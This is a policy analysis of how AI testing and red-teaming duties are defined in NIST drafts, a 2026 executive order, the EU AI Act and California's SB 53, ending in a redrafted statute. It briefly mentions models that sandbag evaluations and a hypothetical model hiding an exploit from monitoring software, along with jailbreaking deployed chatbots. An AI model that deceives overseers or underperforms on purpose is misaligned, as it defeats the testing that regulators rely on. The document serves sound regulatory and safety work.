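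NIST worded the glossary less carefully. It copied the entry for "AI red-teaming" from Executive Order 14110, and that entry covers tests that are irrelevant to Practice 4.2. Elsewhere in the draft, NIST uses the older security meaning when it suggests "cybersecurity red teams" to find out how easily someone could steal the model. The glossary has no entry for evaluation, validation or vulnerability assessment. It defines "model performance" as a capability and adaptability that may or may not include accuracy, which gives an evaluator little to measure.

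The entry for "model flaws" is better because it covers both security vulnerabilities and weak safeguards. Jailbreaks therefore count as flaws, which they do not under many company policies. NIST recommends that developers publish a disclosure policy for model flaws and a safe harbour for researchers who follow it.

A developer who reads past the headings will find answers to most of the six questions:

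- **What is tested.** NIST wants capability evaluations during training, after training, and again once the model is part of a product.
- **Safeguards.** It suggests red-teaming the model without safeguards, with them, and inside a finished system.
- **Inputs.** The choice is open. An appendix lists everything from fixed multiple-choice questions to experts who question the model freely.
- **Claim.** Evaluators should get the best performance they can, using better prompts, extra software and further training, and should allow for any gap between their effort and an attacker's. Red-teamers should try to reach a goal that somebody set beforehand.
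- **Standard.** The developer decides how much risk to tolerate.
- **Report.** For each evaluation, NIST asks for the tasks, the results and enough detail for someone else to repeat the work. For each red-team exercise, it asks for the goal, the team's expertise, and its resources, access and time.

The most important thing left open is the choice of tasks. Under the appendix, a quiz and an uplift study both count as ways to measure a model's misuse risk. Some researchers don't count uplift studies as capability evaluation, so careful readers could disagree about whether a developer that ran only an uplift study had followed Practice 4.1.

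NIST advises that when a red-team exercise uses a substitute for the dangerous task, the substitute should be at least as easy as the real harm. If skilled people with the model can't manage the easier task, they probably couldn't manage the harder one either, whereas failure at a harder substitute wouldn't show whether they could cause the real harm. For capability evaluations, NIST similarly suggests that developers start with cheap, simple tests and move on to expensive ones if the results are worrying or unclear. This saves money, but it works only if the evaluators make a serious effort on the cheap tests.

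Another appendix contains the start of a threat model for chemical and biological misuse. It separates governments from other attackers and describes three types of non-government attacker: an organised violent group with some money, an individual with advanced scientific training, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise. A regulator could reasonably copy these descriptions into a testing duty, because each implies a different test. NIST also tells developers to measure "marginal risk", meaning the danger a model adds to what an attacker could already do with existing tools. To measure this with a capability score, developers need a baseline for comparison.

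### What changed between the drafts

The developer does the testing in both drafts, and nothing in either one obliges it to. The wording on red teams and on bad results became softer in the second:

| Subject | July 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What red-teaming should establish | "verify that an adequately resourced red team is unable to misuse the model" | "Evaluate whether an adequately resourced red team can misuse the model" |
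| Independence | "Rely on red teams comprised of external experts" who are meaningfully independent | Independence is one factor to consider when choosing the team |
| Standard | "Define a risk threshold for each identified threat profile" | Consider risk in the context of the organisation's tolerance |
| Deployment | "Only pursue deployments where misuse risk is adequately managed" | "Adopt appropriate deployment strategies based on misuse risk assessments" |
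| If risk remains too high | Decide whether to modify, delay or cancel | Decide whether to modify or delay |
| How long results last | Define the period that the results apply to | No set period; consider what attackers may later learn |

The change in the first row is an improvement, because no exercise can verify that a red team is unable to misuse a model, while a test can establish what the later wording describes. The other changes make the guidance harder to turn into a rule. A regulator can check whether a red team came from outside the company and whether the company wrote down a threshold for each threat, but can't easily check whether the company "considered" independence. NIST's list of key updates mentions new appendices, marginal risk, open models and the supply chain, but not the softer wording.

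### The classified cyber tests of 2026

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which President Trump issued on 2 June 2026, directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, to develop "a classified benchmarking process to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models". The process will also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify after consulting other officials.

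The order gives no further definition. A developer could judge for itself whether its model met the conditions in section 3(k) of Executive Order 14110, but under the new order it has to ask the government. The new order is also much narrower, because its tests concern only hacking. A model that outperformed virologists but was poor at finding software flaws would stay below the threshold.

The order answers one of the six questions well, since it makes plain that the government wants to know what a model can do. It describes the object of the test only as "AI models". Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations argues in *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* (Ferren and Nguyen) that this is not enough, because a model that looks unremarkable when tested alone could become a potent hacking tool once somebody connects it to other software and real networks. He wants the designation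 to cover the whole system. He considers this definition the order's most difficult provision, because one that is too narrow would let dangerous models escape testing and one that is too broad would overwhelm the few people able to do the work.

The order doesn't mention safeguards, so a developer can't tell from it whether to hand over its model with or without them. The NSA presumably understands that refusals can hide a model's ability. The word "benchmarking" suggests a fixed set of tasks without requiring one. The government will share its assessments with developers "as appropriate".

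Keeping test questions secret prevents anyone from training a model on them and keeps descriptions of useful attacks out of circulation. The government could still publish its testing method, including how much effort its testers make and which tools they use, without revealing any questions. If it doesn't, outsiders can't tell whether a model fell below the threshold because the model was weak or because the test was inadequate.

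A developer that takes part gives the government access to a covered model "for a period of up to 30 days" before releasing it to other trusted partners. The words "up to" make 30 days the maximum, so a single day would comply, although Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) describes this as access 30 days before release. An abandoned version had allowed for 90 days. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, called the cut a "game changer" because companies could fit the review in alongside their other pre-release work. The shorter period also limits elicitation, which can take weeks for a single kind of risk.

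The access clause also applies to models that are already covered. Somebody has to test a model to find out whether it is covered. The order says only that developers can "engage" the government on the question, and it leaves the framework to set how much access that involves. Sacks wrote that the framework is meant for models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", not for small updates, but the order contains no such limit. A small update could matter if it made a model much better at using tools.

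A high score carries no penalty. The order rules out using this section to require a licence or clearance for releasing a model. A covered model becomes eligible for a programme that gives selected partners early access so they can repair the flaws the model finds. Matthew Ferren, writing alongside Nguyen, expects the leading American laboratories to take part, if only to head off stricter regulation. He doubts that the partners' head start will last, since other models may soon have the same abilities.

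CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that an official confirmed the government had finished the framework by its 1 August deadline, but did not describe the contents. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the tests as assessments of offensive ability before wider release. The White House did not disclose the testing metrics or a starting date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026), and would not reveal who had seen the document, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). It had still not published the framework when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) came out in September.

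Later that month six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a separate voluntary document at the White House. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the companies pledged to monitor their systems' capabilities and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on assessing their safety practices. A company could keep this pledge by working with an auditor who only reads policies and interviews staff, or with an evaluator who attacks the model but never asks who can copy the weights. Evaluators told NPR that they work without uniform rules and have less power than the companies they assess.

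### Article 55 of the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires testing of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", a category that overlaps heavily with dual-use foundation models. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the 2023 American threshold.

Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to "perform model evaluation" using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model" to identify and mitigate systemic risks. Neither "model evaluation" nor "adversarial testing" is among the 68 definitions in Article 3 of the Act. Article 3 does define "validation data", using "validation" in the machine-learning sense, as data for assessing a trained system and adjusting its settings.

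Article 55 includes adversarial testing in model evaluation, so a provider can't comply by running only a fixed set of test questions. It requires testing of "the model", which suggests that testing a filtered chatbot would not be enough, although a provider could argue that it reached the model through the chatbot. The article does not mention safeguards, and it sets no standard beyond the phrase "state of the art". That phrase won't go out of date, but experts disagree about what it includes, and a provider and the regulator could each find a respectable expert to support them.

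Under Annex XI of the Act, the technical documentation for these models must describe the provider's evaluation strategies in detail, including the results, criteria, metrics and method for identifying limitations. It must also describe the provider's measures for internal or external adversarial testing, and the annex gives red-teaming as an example. European law therefore treats red-teaming as one form of adversarial testing, and adversarial testing as one part of model evaluation. The annex qualifies the adversarial testing item with "where applicable", even though Article 55 makes such testing compulsory for every provider in the category. The sensible reading is that the main text prevails, but drafters elsewhere would do better not to copy the annex's wording.

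Under an explanatory recital, the provider should evaluate the model "in particular prior to its first placing on the market", through internal or independent external testing as appropriate. The provider therefore tests its own model unless something else requires it to use outside testers.

The Code of Practice, a voluntary document published in July 2025, supplies much of what the Act leaves out. A provider can show that it complies with Article 55 by following the Code; otherwise, it must show that its own methods are adequate. In the chapter on safety and security, signatories promise to evaluate a model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects" and to do some open-ended testing for behaviour that nobody predicted. The chapter's examples of methods include question sets, benchmarks, red-teaming and human uplift studies.

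An appendix on model evaluations then adds requirements on quality:

- **Rigour.** Evaluations must be valid, both inside the test and beyond it, and someone else must be able to reproduce them.
- **Elicitation.** Evaluators must try to avoid underestimating the model, and must guard against a model that deliberately underperforms. Their methods have to match what a relevant attacker could do, such as adding tools or training the model further.
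- **Safeguards.** Signatories must also assess whether their mitigations work and how people might get around them.
- **Outside testers.** Qualified independent evaluators must take part as well, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or the company looked for such evaluators and could not find any.

The rule on elicitation answers the question about safeguards better than anything else in these documents. If the relevant attacker has stolen the weights, evaluators can't claim to have matched that attacker while leaving the model's refusals on. The phrase "and/or" is weaker, because a signatory could cite it to justify measuring only what its model can do and not how likely the model is to do it, although the Code also expects the method to suit the risk.

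Companies that sign the Code set their own standard for passing, as in NIST's drafts, by writing their own criteria for an acceptable risk. They promise to go ahead with a model only if it meets those criteria, which is a firmer commitment than the one in NIST's second draft.

A provider also has far more to lose in Europe than in Washington if it misinterprets "adversarial testing". The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand a provider's documentation and, if that is not enough, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, using the provider's interface or source code. It can also require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine it up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

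### California's SB 53 and the laws that followed it

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main testing provisions apply to a "large frontier developer". National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that this means a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

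Such a company must publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company approaches, among other things, "defining and assessing thresholds" for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk and "using third parties to assess" those risks. The California statute defines catastrophic risk in detail, including a figure of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It doesn't define "assess", so the developer chooses the test.

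*California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes these as requirements that companies can fill in as they establish best practices. The answers to nearly all of the six questions will therefore be in each company's framework. One company might promise to spend four weeks testing a version of its model that doesn't refuse requests, and to compare the results with a baseline set by working virologists. Another might promise "appropriate evaluations informed by expert judgement". The first promise gives the state something to enforce, but companies have a reason to prefer the vaguer one because it carries less legal risk, and penalties for breaking a promise run up to $1 million per violation.

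Before it deploys a new or substantially modified model, a large developer must publish a summary of its assessments and their results, including how far third parties were involved. It must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using its models internally. A bad result does not automatically stop a release, because the developer's own framework determines what happens next. The state can act if the developer violates that framework, fails to publish required documents, or makes a materially false statement.

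In one provision of SB 53, the meaning of "evaluation" could decide whether a company breaks the law. Developers must report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, except during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Suppose engineers are measuring a model's coding skill and it hides an exploit from their monitoring software. They did not design the test to elicit deception, so the exception may not cover the incident and the developer may have to report it. If they had been testing for deception, the exception would cover the same conduct. An open-ended red-teaming exercise is even harder to classify, because the testers are looking for anything that goes wrong.

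Whether anyone can check the companies' claims is disputed. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides "no systematic way to verify compliance", so enforcement would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) says that early rules on AI might lock in poor methods, while waiting could leave the public exposed. In its account, SB 53 therefore lets companies choose their own practices in exchange for disclosing evidence, which public bodies are empowered to check.

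These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the state can punish a false statement but has few routine ways to discover one. *Trust but Verify* concludes that California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", and lists the level of detail in company frameworks among the choices the state still has to make. For testing duties, that choice may matter more than anything in the statute, because if officials accept frameworks that name no test, even excellent auditors will have little to verify.

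In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). One sets standards for "independent verification organizations" and the other creates a registry of evaluators. A group of experts was due to advise him in November on whether to define an adequate AI audit.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow a similar pattern to California's law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It defends mandated transparency as the right place to start because the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. That is a good argument against writing a particular set of test questions into a statute, but a weaker one against requiring a company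 to state whether its safeguards were on during testing, since that will still be worth knowing after every current benchmark is obsolete.

### One duty and two tests

Suppose the invented developer is large enough to fall under SB 53. Under its framework, the developer will treat a model as dangerous if the model gives "substantial help" to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The developer promises to assess each new model against that threshold but doesn't name a method.

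One team could give the 75 virology problems from the capability evaluation to a copy of the model that doesn't refuse requests. If the model again beat the working virologists, the team would report that it has probably crossed the threshold. A second team could recruit 160 people with no laboratory experience and ask them all to carry out a harmless procedure, half with the same copy of the model and a search engine, and half with only the search engine. If five people succeeded with the model and four without it, this team would report no sign of substantial help.

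Both teams have assessed the model against the threshold, and both reports are accurate. The first test does not show whether a beginner could turn the model's answers into successful laboratory work. The second does not show how much the model would help a thief who already has some training, and it had too few successes to rule out a doubling of a beginner's chances. If the developer ran both tests, it would have to summarise both before deployment, but if it ran only the second, it could release the model with a clean assessment and still keep every promise in its framework.

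The problem also arises outside California. NIST's appendix lists both quizzes and uplift studies as ways to measure misuse risk, and the European Code of Practice gives both as examples of model evaluation. The Code's other rules would make it harder to rely on the second test alone, because a signatory has to match the attackers relevant to the risk, including trained thieves.

### What each text leaves open

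Drafters have done best at specifying the claim, since most of these texts at least indicate that they are about dangerous capabilities. They have done worst at specifying the standard. In four of the five texts below, the developer decides what counts as a bad result or has to work out what the law expects, and in the other, the government keeps the standard secret. The two binding laws, Article 55 and SB 53, also do not specify whether safeguards should be on during a test.

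| | What is tested | Safeguards | Inputs | Claim | Standard | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **NIST, second draft** (voluntary) | The model, alone and in a product | Suggests testing with and without | **Open** | What the model can do; whether attackers can get past its safeguards | **Open:** the developer's own tolerance | Tasks, methods, results, and the red team's resources |
| **Executive Order 14409** (voluntary) | "AI models"; **open** on tools | **Open** | **Open,** though "benchmarking" suggests a fixed set | Advanced cyber capabilities | A threshold, but classified | **Open:** shared "as appropriate" |
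| **EU AI Act, Article 55 and Annex XI** (binding) | The model | **Open** | Partly open: some testing must be adversarial | **Partly open:** "systemic risks" | **Open:** "state of the art" | Strategies, criteria, metrics and results |
| **EU Code of Practice** (voluntary) | The model, as attackers or users might equip it | Elicitation must match relevant attackers | Partly open: some testing must be open-ended | **Partly open:** capabilities, propensities "and/or" effects | **Open:** the company's own criteria | Enough detail to reproduce the evaluations |
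| **California's SB 53** (binding) | The model | **Open** | **Open** | Capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk | **Open:** the company's own thresholds | A published summary; **open** on method |

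## How to write a precise testing requirement

A drafter can close most of the gaps in these laws by answering the six questions in the duty itself: what the developer must test, which safeguards stay on, how freely the testers may change their inputs, what claim the result should support, what standard it must meet and what the report must contain. A wrong answer to one can make the rest useless. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline of a future standard, gives the example of an organisation that wants to know whether its AI system is secure but tests only the model. Even an excellent test of the model would not cover the infrastructure around it.

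A legal duty needs five more parts:

- **A trigger**, which fixes when the developer must test and when it must test again.
- **Rules about the testers**, including who may employ them and what access they get.
- **A minimum effort**, because a short search usually finds less and so makes the model look safer.
- **A record** that lets someone else check the work later.
- **A consequence** for each result.

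### Redrafting one sentence

A developer could comply with the draft requirement "Developers shall red-team the model before release" by having two engineers question its finished chatbot the night before launch.

A regulator should first list the risks she is worried about, because each needs its own test. A thief with a copy of the weights might use the model's knowledge of viruses, which only a capability evaluation measures. A customer might trick the chatbot into helping, so she needs red-teaming. The chatbot might also give dangerous answers to people who simply ask, and output-behaviour testing measures how often this happens. She also needs a vulnerability assessment to find out how a thief could get the weights.

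She leaves out model validation. The law can require the bank to do this, because the bank knows what its loan tool is for, and require the developer to supply documents and give notice before replacing the model.

Her new draft has eight clauses, with illustrative numbers:

1. **Timing.** "Release" means giving anyone except the testers and the regulator access to the model, or to a product built on it, including a trial. The developer shall repeat clauses 2 to 4 before it releases a version that it has trained further or connected to new tools.
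2. **Capability evaluation.** Within 90 days of the end of training, and before release, the developer shall measure the most that the model can do to help a person with two years of laboratory training make a virus more dangerous. The evaluators shall use a copy without refusals or filters, and any prompts, tools and further training that such a person could obtain. They shall work for at least four weeks, then continue until another week adds less than two percentage points to the score on their practice problems, or until twelve weeks have passed. They shall compare the final score, on 75 problems that nobody used for practice, with the average of 30 working virologists who have a search engine and half an hour for each problem.
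3. **Red-teaming.** Before release, testers shall search for a way to make the chatbot, configured as customers will use it, give a person with no training in biology practical help with a dangerous virus beyond what a standard textbook contains. They shall adapt their attempts to the replies, spend at least 600 hours and work in at least ten languages. After any repair, new testers shall spend 100 hours looking for another way.
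4. **Output-behaviour testing.** Before release, the developer shall put to the same chatbot a number of dangerous biology questions, fixed beforehand, that the regulator has chosen and the developer has not seen. It shall show with 95% confidence that fewer than one answer in 1,000 to such questions gives the help described in clause 3.
5. **Vulnerability assessment.** Before training ends, and every year afterwards, an assessor shall list the people, accounts and programs that can copy the weights, and any weakness that would let an attacker do so. She shall rank them by the harm to the public if someone used them.
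6. **Testers.** People from outside the developer's group of companies, whose pay does not depend on the result, shall carry out clauses 3 and 5 and shall write and mark the final problems in clause 2. They may also make their own attempt at those problems, and the higher score counts. The developer shall give them the access they need and shall not change their conclusions.
7. **Report and record.** At least 14 days before release, the developer shall send the regulator the version, safeguards, methods, hours and results of every test it started, and a list of what the testers could not measure. It shall keep all prompts, replies and scores for five years.
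8. **Consequences.** If the model does as well as the virologists, the developer shall not publish its weights, and shall let only named staff copy them. Until clause 2 is complete, it shall guard the weights as if the model had reached that level. It shall repair the most serious weaknesses found under clause 5 within 30 days. It shall not release the chatbot if the new testers in clause 3 find another way, or if the result of clause 4 misses the limit.

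The draft is far longer than the sentence it replaces. Each addition closes a loophole, and most of them cost something:

| Added words | Loophole closed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| "including a trial" | The developer calls its launch a preview | Feedback from early users comes later |
| "trained further or connected to new tools" | It tests a weak first version and sells a stronger one | A small update can trigger months of work, unless the regulator lists minor changes that need only clause 4 |
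| "without refusals or filters" | It reports a refusal as a lack of knowledge | Someone must make and guard a more dangerous copy |
| "until another week adds less than two percentage points" | It stops while the score is still rising | The launch date is uncertain, and one unproductive week can end the work too soon |
| "half an hour for each problem" | It gives famous experts unlimited time, so that the model looks weak beside them | Up to 1,125 hours of virologists' time |
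| "configured as customers will use it" | It turns on stricter filters for the test | Engineers cannot change the filters between the test and launch |
| "adapt their attempts" | It replays old jailbreaks that it has already fixed | Two teams will get different results |
| "ten languages" | It tests only in English | Qualified testers are harder to find |
| "the developer has not seen" | It trains the chatbot on the test questions | The regulator needs its own biologists and new questions each time |
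| "with 95% confidence" | It asks fifty questions and reports no failures | About 3,000 independent questions, all answered safely |
| "every test it started" | It repeats a failed test until it passes | More paperwork, and some embarrassment |

The last loophole is to repeat the test and report only a result with no failures. A chatbot with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 answers has about a 5% chance of producing such a result on 3,000 questions, so a developer that ran ten of these tests would have about a 40% chance of getting at least one to show the regulator. Fixing the number of questions beforehand stops a developer from responding to a failure by adding questions until the failure rate looks low enough.

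The timing in the original sentence was also wrong for two of the four tests. Someone could steal the weights before release, so the developer has to assess their security before training ends and measure the model's ability soon afterwards. Some duties may belong to someone other than the developer. Under an AI security standard from ETSI, a European standards body, systems undergo security tests before release and their operators test them again before deployment, according to HackerOne's *Europe’s New AI Security Standard*.

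After a red team gets past a chatbot's safeguards, Clause 8 of the draft requires the repaired chatbot to withstand 100 more hours of attack. Banning every chatbot that failed once would be simpler, but few could pass if the testers were good, and developers would look for bad testers. A determined group could attack for more than 100 hours, so by setting the number of hours, the legislator chooses how much resistance to demand.

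The tests in the draft still don't measure how much the model would help a complete beginner in a laboratory. A legislator who worries about beginners could add an uplift study. These studies are slow and expensive, so she might require one only for models that reach the level in clause 2.

These duties would also be far too heavy for a small company with a weak model. Researchers at GovAI told NIST that developers of less capable models could follow lighter versions of its guidance. A statute could do the same by applying only clause 4 to models trained with less than a set amount of computation.

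### Independence and access

"Independent" needs to be defined as carefully as "red-team". In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) use "third-party" for people outside the team that designs, develops and deploys a system. Taken literally, this includes employees of the same company who work on other teams. That may be good enough for the voluntary reviews they mainly have in mind, but a statute should exclude the company's whole corporate group, as clause 6 does.

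Even testers that the developer doesn't own have a reason to please it if it chooses and pays them. This is true even when their fee for this job is fixed, because they would like to be hired for the next model. The regulator could assign testers from an approved list and send the developer the bill. This would still cost public money and might cause delays, since few people can do the work. Kim and colleagues note that processes for training and accrediting AI auditors are still at an early stage.

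Outsiders need access, expertise and resources as well as independence. Ee and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, list all four as conditions for effective outside scrutiny. The lack of any one can undermine the test. An independent virologist with only an ordinary chatbot account cannot carry out clause 2, and neither can a skilled team with full access but only two days.

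The requirement should give testers the access their test needs. The red team in clause 3 needs little more access than customers have, plus a promise that the developer will not sue. A developer that normally closes suspicious accounts can close the testers' accounts too, provided that they may open new ones as an attacker would. The evaluators in clause 2 need a copy of the model without refusals, and permission to train it further. The assessor in clause 5 needs to see staff lists and the servers. The developer will be most reluctant to show these, so it could ask her to work on its premises.

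Kim and colleagues note that internal auditors may have conflicts of interest, while external ones may lack critical information. This trade-off is worse for elicitation, because a developer's own engineers usually know best how to get good work out of their model. Clause 6 therefore has the engineers do most of the elicitation, while outsiders write and mark the final problems and can try for a better score. The higher score counts, because a capability evaluation can only establish a lower bound. The developer gains nothing from a lazy attempt if the outsiders beat its score, but it does gain if they are lazy too.

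The testers must also be free to report what they found without the developer's approval, which METR needed for its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer has a fair reason to keep a working jailbreak out of a public document, so the law could let it remove such details from the published version while the regulator receives the full version.

### How much to fix in law

Many specialists would object that the redraft is too detailed. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, place legal requirements on a spectrum. At one end are principles, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", and at the other are rules that tell developers to follow a particular protocol. They describe three versions of a testing duty:

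- The most abstract would require companies to use "adequate methods for empirically testing the properties of their systems".
- A more specific version would name model evaluations and red-teaming, explain their purpose, and outline the tests. It might list the kinds of ability to evaluate, require independent third parties, and require that the results inform decisions about deployment.
- The most specific would prescribe the whole testing regime in detail.

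They recommend keeping testing requirements fairly abstract for now, even though 98% of respondents in their earlier survey of 51 experts on AI safety and governance agreed that leading laboratories should evaluate their models for dangerous capabilities and commission external red teams.

The case for specific rules is mostly practical. A company can tell before launch whether it has complied, and a regulator can prove when it has not. Results from two developers are easier to compare if both followed the same procedure. Specific rules also treat competitors equally, whereas a vague word such as "adequate" gives an advantage to whichever company interprets it most loosely. Schuett and colleagues accept that specific rules offer more certainty and are easier to enforce. They add that rules are often preferable where a company's interests diverge from the public's, which they assume is true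 of AI developers.

They argue against detailed rules because the field is "currently more art than science". A method of elicitation written into law this year may be obsolete next year, and a developer that used it faithfully would then underestimate what its model can do. The best method can also differ between models, and the developer's employees are the ones with the technical skill and inside information to choose it. Detailed rules can encourage box-ticking too, because once a statute names a set of questions, a developer can train its model to pass them without making it any safer. Ee and colleagues similarly want guidelines to specify outcomes instead of technical methods.

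These are good arguments for leaving the method open, but they hardly apply to the rest of the clause. In ten years it will matter just as much whether the testers worked for the developer, how long they spent, and whether anyone kept the results. Even the second of Schuett's three versions includes outside testers and the abilities to be evaluated, so it is closer to the redraft than the word "abstract" suggests.

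Developers' expertise is also a weaker reason to let them choose the method than it seems, because the engineers who know best how to bring out a model's abilities work for a company that benefits from a low score. Schuett and colleagues recognize this problem and propose close oversight by regulators and third parties. Overseers need to know what the developer did, so a requirement that leaves the method flexible must also include a strict duty to report the method used.

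Schuett and colleagues base their advice on seven stated assumptions, and they accept that more rules might be preferable if those prove wrong. One assumption is that regulators have limited expertise and access to information. That was reasonable in 2024, but it is less true now, at least in Britain and America, where government testers have since found serious weaknesses in OpenAI's products. Schuett and colleagues also expected regulation to become more rule-based over time.

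The remaining dispute is about whether to include numbers, such as 600 hours, ten languages or one answer in 1,000. A number gives the regulator something to enforce, but it can be badly wrong, and a company may stop work as soon as it reaches the minimum. Without a number, the courts will eventually have to decide how many hours are "adequate".

GovAI's comments to NIST, whose lead author was also Schuett, suggest a way to handle vague words that nobody can yet replace. They advised NIST to leave some ambiguity in its definition of a dual-use foundation model but to list models likely to fall inside or outside it. The regulator could likewise publish examples of what counts as "practical help" in the redraft, such as correcting a mistake in someone's plan to alter a dangerous virus, and of what doesn't, such as explaining how vaccines work. A judge would still have to decide hard cases,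 but there should be fewer of them.

### The state of the technical standards

One compromise is to put the claim and the report in the statute and leave the method to technical standards, which experts can revise without a new law. This works only if the standards exist and their terms have the meanings the statute requires.

The most important standards work is happening at ISO and IEC, two international bodies that write AI standards through a joint subcommittee called SC 42. The members of SC 42 are national standards bodies, which send experts. According to InDiplomacy (2026), the subcommittee's April 2026 meeting in Singapore drew more than 250 experts and representatives of over 35 countries. Members comment on successive drafts until they reach consensus, then vote.

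They have already published ISO/IEC's *Overview of testing AI systems* (2025), which adapts older standards for software testing to AI. It defines 46 terms, but not red-teaming, evaluation or vulnerability. NIST's 2025 outline has its own working definitions, some of them taken from ISO:

| Term | ISO/IEC | NIST's outline |
|---|---|---|
| **Testing** | "activities conducted to facilitate discovery or evaluation of properties" of a test item | "strictly specified determination of one or more measurable and operationalized characteristics", by a repeatable procedure |
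| **Evaluation** | Not defined | Determining "if or to what extent an evaluation target meets or exceeds" a set of criteria |
| **Verification** | Confirmation by objective evidence "that specified requirements have been fulfilled" | Ensuring that "design and development outputs meet the input requirements" |
| **Validation** | Confirmation by objective evidence that the system meets the requirements "for a specific intended use or application" | Ensuring that products "meet the requirements for the specified application or intended use" |
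| **Red-teaming** | Not defined | Not defined |

The two definitions of validation agree, so a statute could use either for the bank's duty to validate its loan tool. It should not take "validation data" from the next entry in the ISO/IEC list, because the phrase has its machine-learning meaning there.

The definitions of testing differ much more. ISO/IEC's definition includes discovery, and the software standards behind it cover unscripted testing, so a red team that changes its approach after every reply is carrying out a test. NIST's definition requires a strictly specified, repeatable procedure, so the fixed questions in clause 4 count as a test but the search in clause 3 probably doesn't. If a law required developers to "test" their models and used NIST's outline to define the word, a company could argue that it had no duty to red-team.

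NIST acknowledges that some common uses of "red teaming" in AI conflict with each other and with usage in other fields, and promises to avoid such inconsistencies in its full draft on testing. It launched its "zero drafts" project in March 2025 to speed up the writing of standards, and accepted comments on the testing outline until September of that year. By 30 July 2026, NIST had published a draft on documentation but still listed only the outline for testing.

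Even a finished zero draft would be only a proposal. NIST plans to send it to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States at SC 42. If the committee puts it forward and SC 42 accepts it, it will go through the usual consensus process, in which NIST expects to have no more influence than a typical contributor. NIST also says the standard will be a general framework that does not prescribe particular methods. NIST's TEVV-Athlon draft is more practical, but ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a way for organisations to build their own evaluations, so a law that only required developers to follow it would let them choose their own tests.

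SC 42 is developing a definition of red-teaming with the subcommittee for software engineering, as part of a planned ISO/IEC technical specification called *Red teaming*. A technical specification is less formal than a full international standard. The scope of this one includes terminology, methods for planning and running an exercise, and procedures for reporting the findings. SC 42 registered the project in April 2025, and in August 2026 the German standards body still listed it as an approved work item, the stage at which it began.

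Another planned ISO/IEC specification, *Quality assessment of prompt-based text-to-text systems that utilize generative AI*, builds on the unfinished red-teaming specification. It would cover systems such as chatbots, and it treats safety as a part of quality. Singapore proposed it, and the working group has prepared a draft. A third specification, on verification and validation, was also still a draft in 2026.

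None of this is unusually slow. An old ISO planning sheet allows two years for a standard on the accelerated track and three on the default one, and ISO calculated that the standards it published in 2002 had taken an average of 3.6 years. The *Overview of testing AI systems* needed more than five months to get from its final draft to publication. A developer can release several models in that time. In the presentation *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, Dunietz, the head of NIST's AI standards group, reports that people keep asking for standards to be finished as soon as possible and also for a very wide range of experts to be consulted. Each request is sensible, but consulting more people usually takes longer.

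### Dividing the work between statute and standard

The compromise is still the best available option, but only if the statute can operate before the standards are complete. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) points out that a statute can create a duty and leave its operation to later rules, and that the European Union's system depends partly on technical standards that are not yet complete. If the later rules are late, the duty is binding before anyone knows what it requires.

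The redrafted statute would fix the parts that are unlikely to become outdated: what the developer tests, the state of the safeguards, the claim, the independence of the testers, the report and the consequences. The hours, languages and error rates would go into a schedule that the regulator could revise every year, with default values that apply from the first day. The testers would choose the method until a good standard existed.

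Suppose a statute prescribed today's prompts. If someone later published a cheap way to make models much better at laboratory problems, the required tests would give scores that were too low. Clause 2 would not need to be amended, because it already requires evaluators to use whatever a trained thief could obtain.

Developers' results are harder to compare when their evaluators put in different amounts of effort. One developer's evaluators might score 64% after eight weeks and another's 50% after four, and reporting the time spent would not show how the scores would differ with equal effort. In addition to each developer's own evaluation, the regulator could ask all developers to run the same small set of problems with the same tools. Developers would eventually train their models to do well on that set, so its scores should be used only for comparison. Legal consequences would still depend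 on results from new problems that the developer had not seen.

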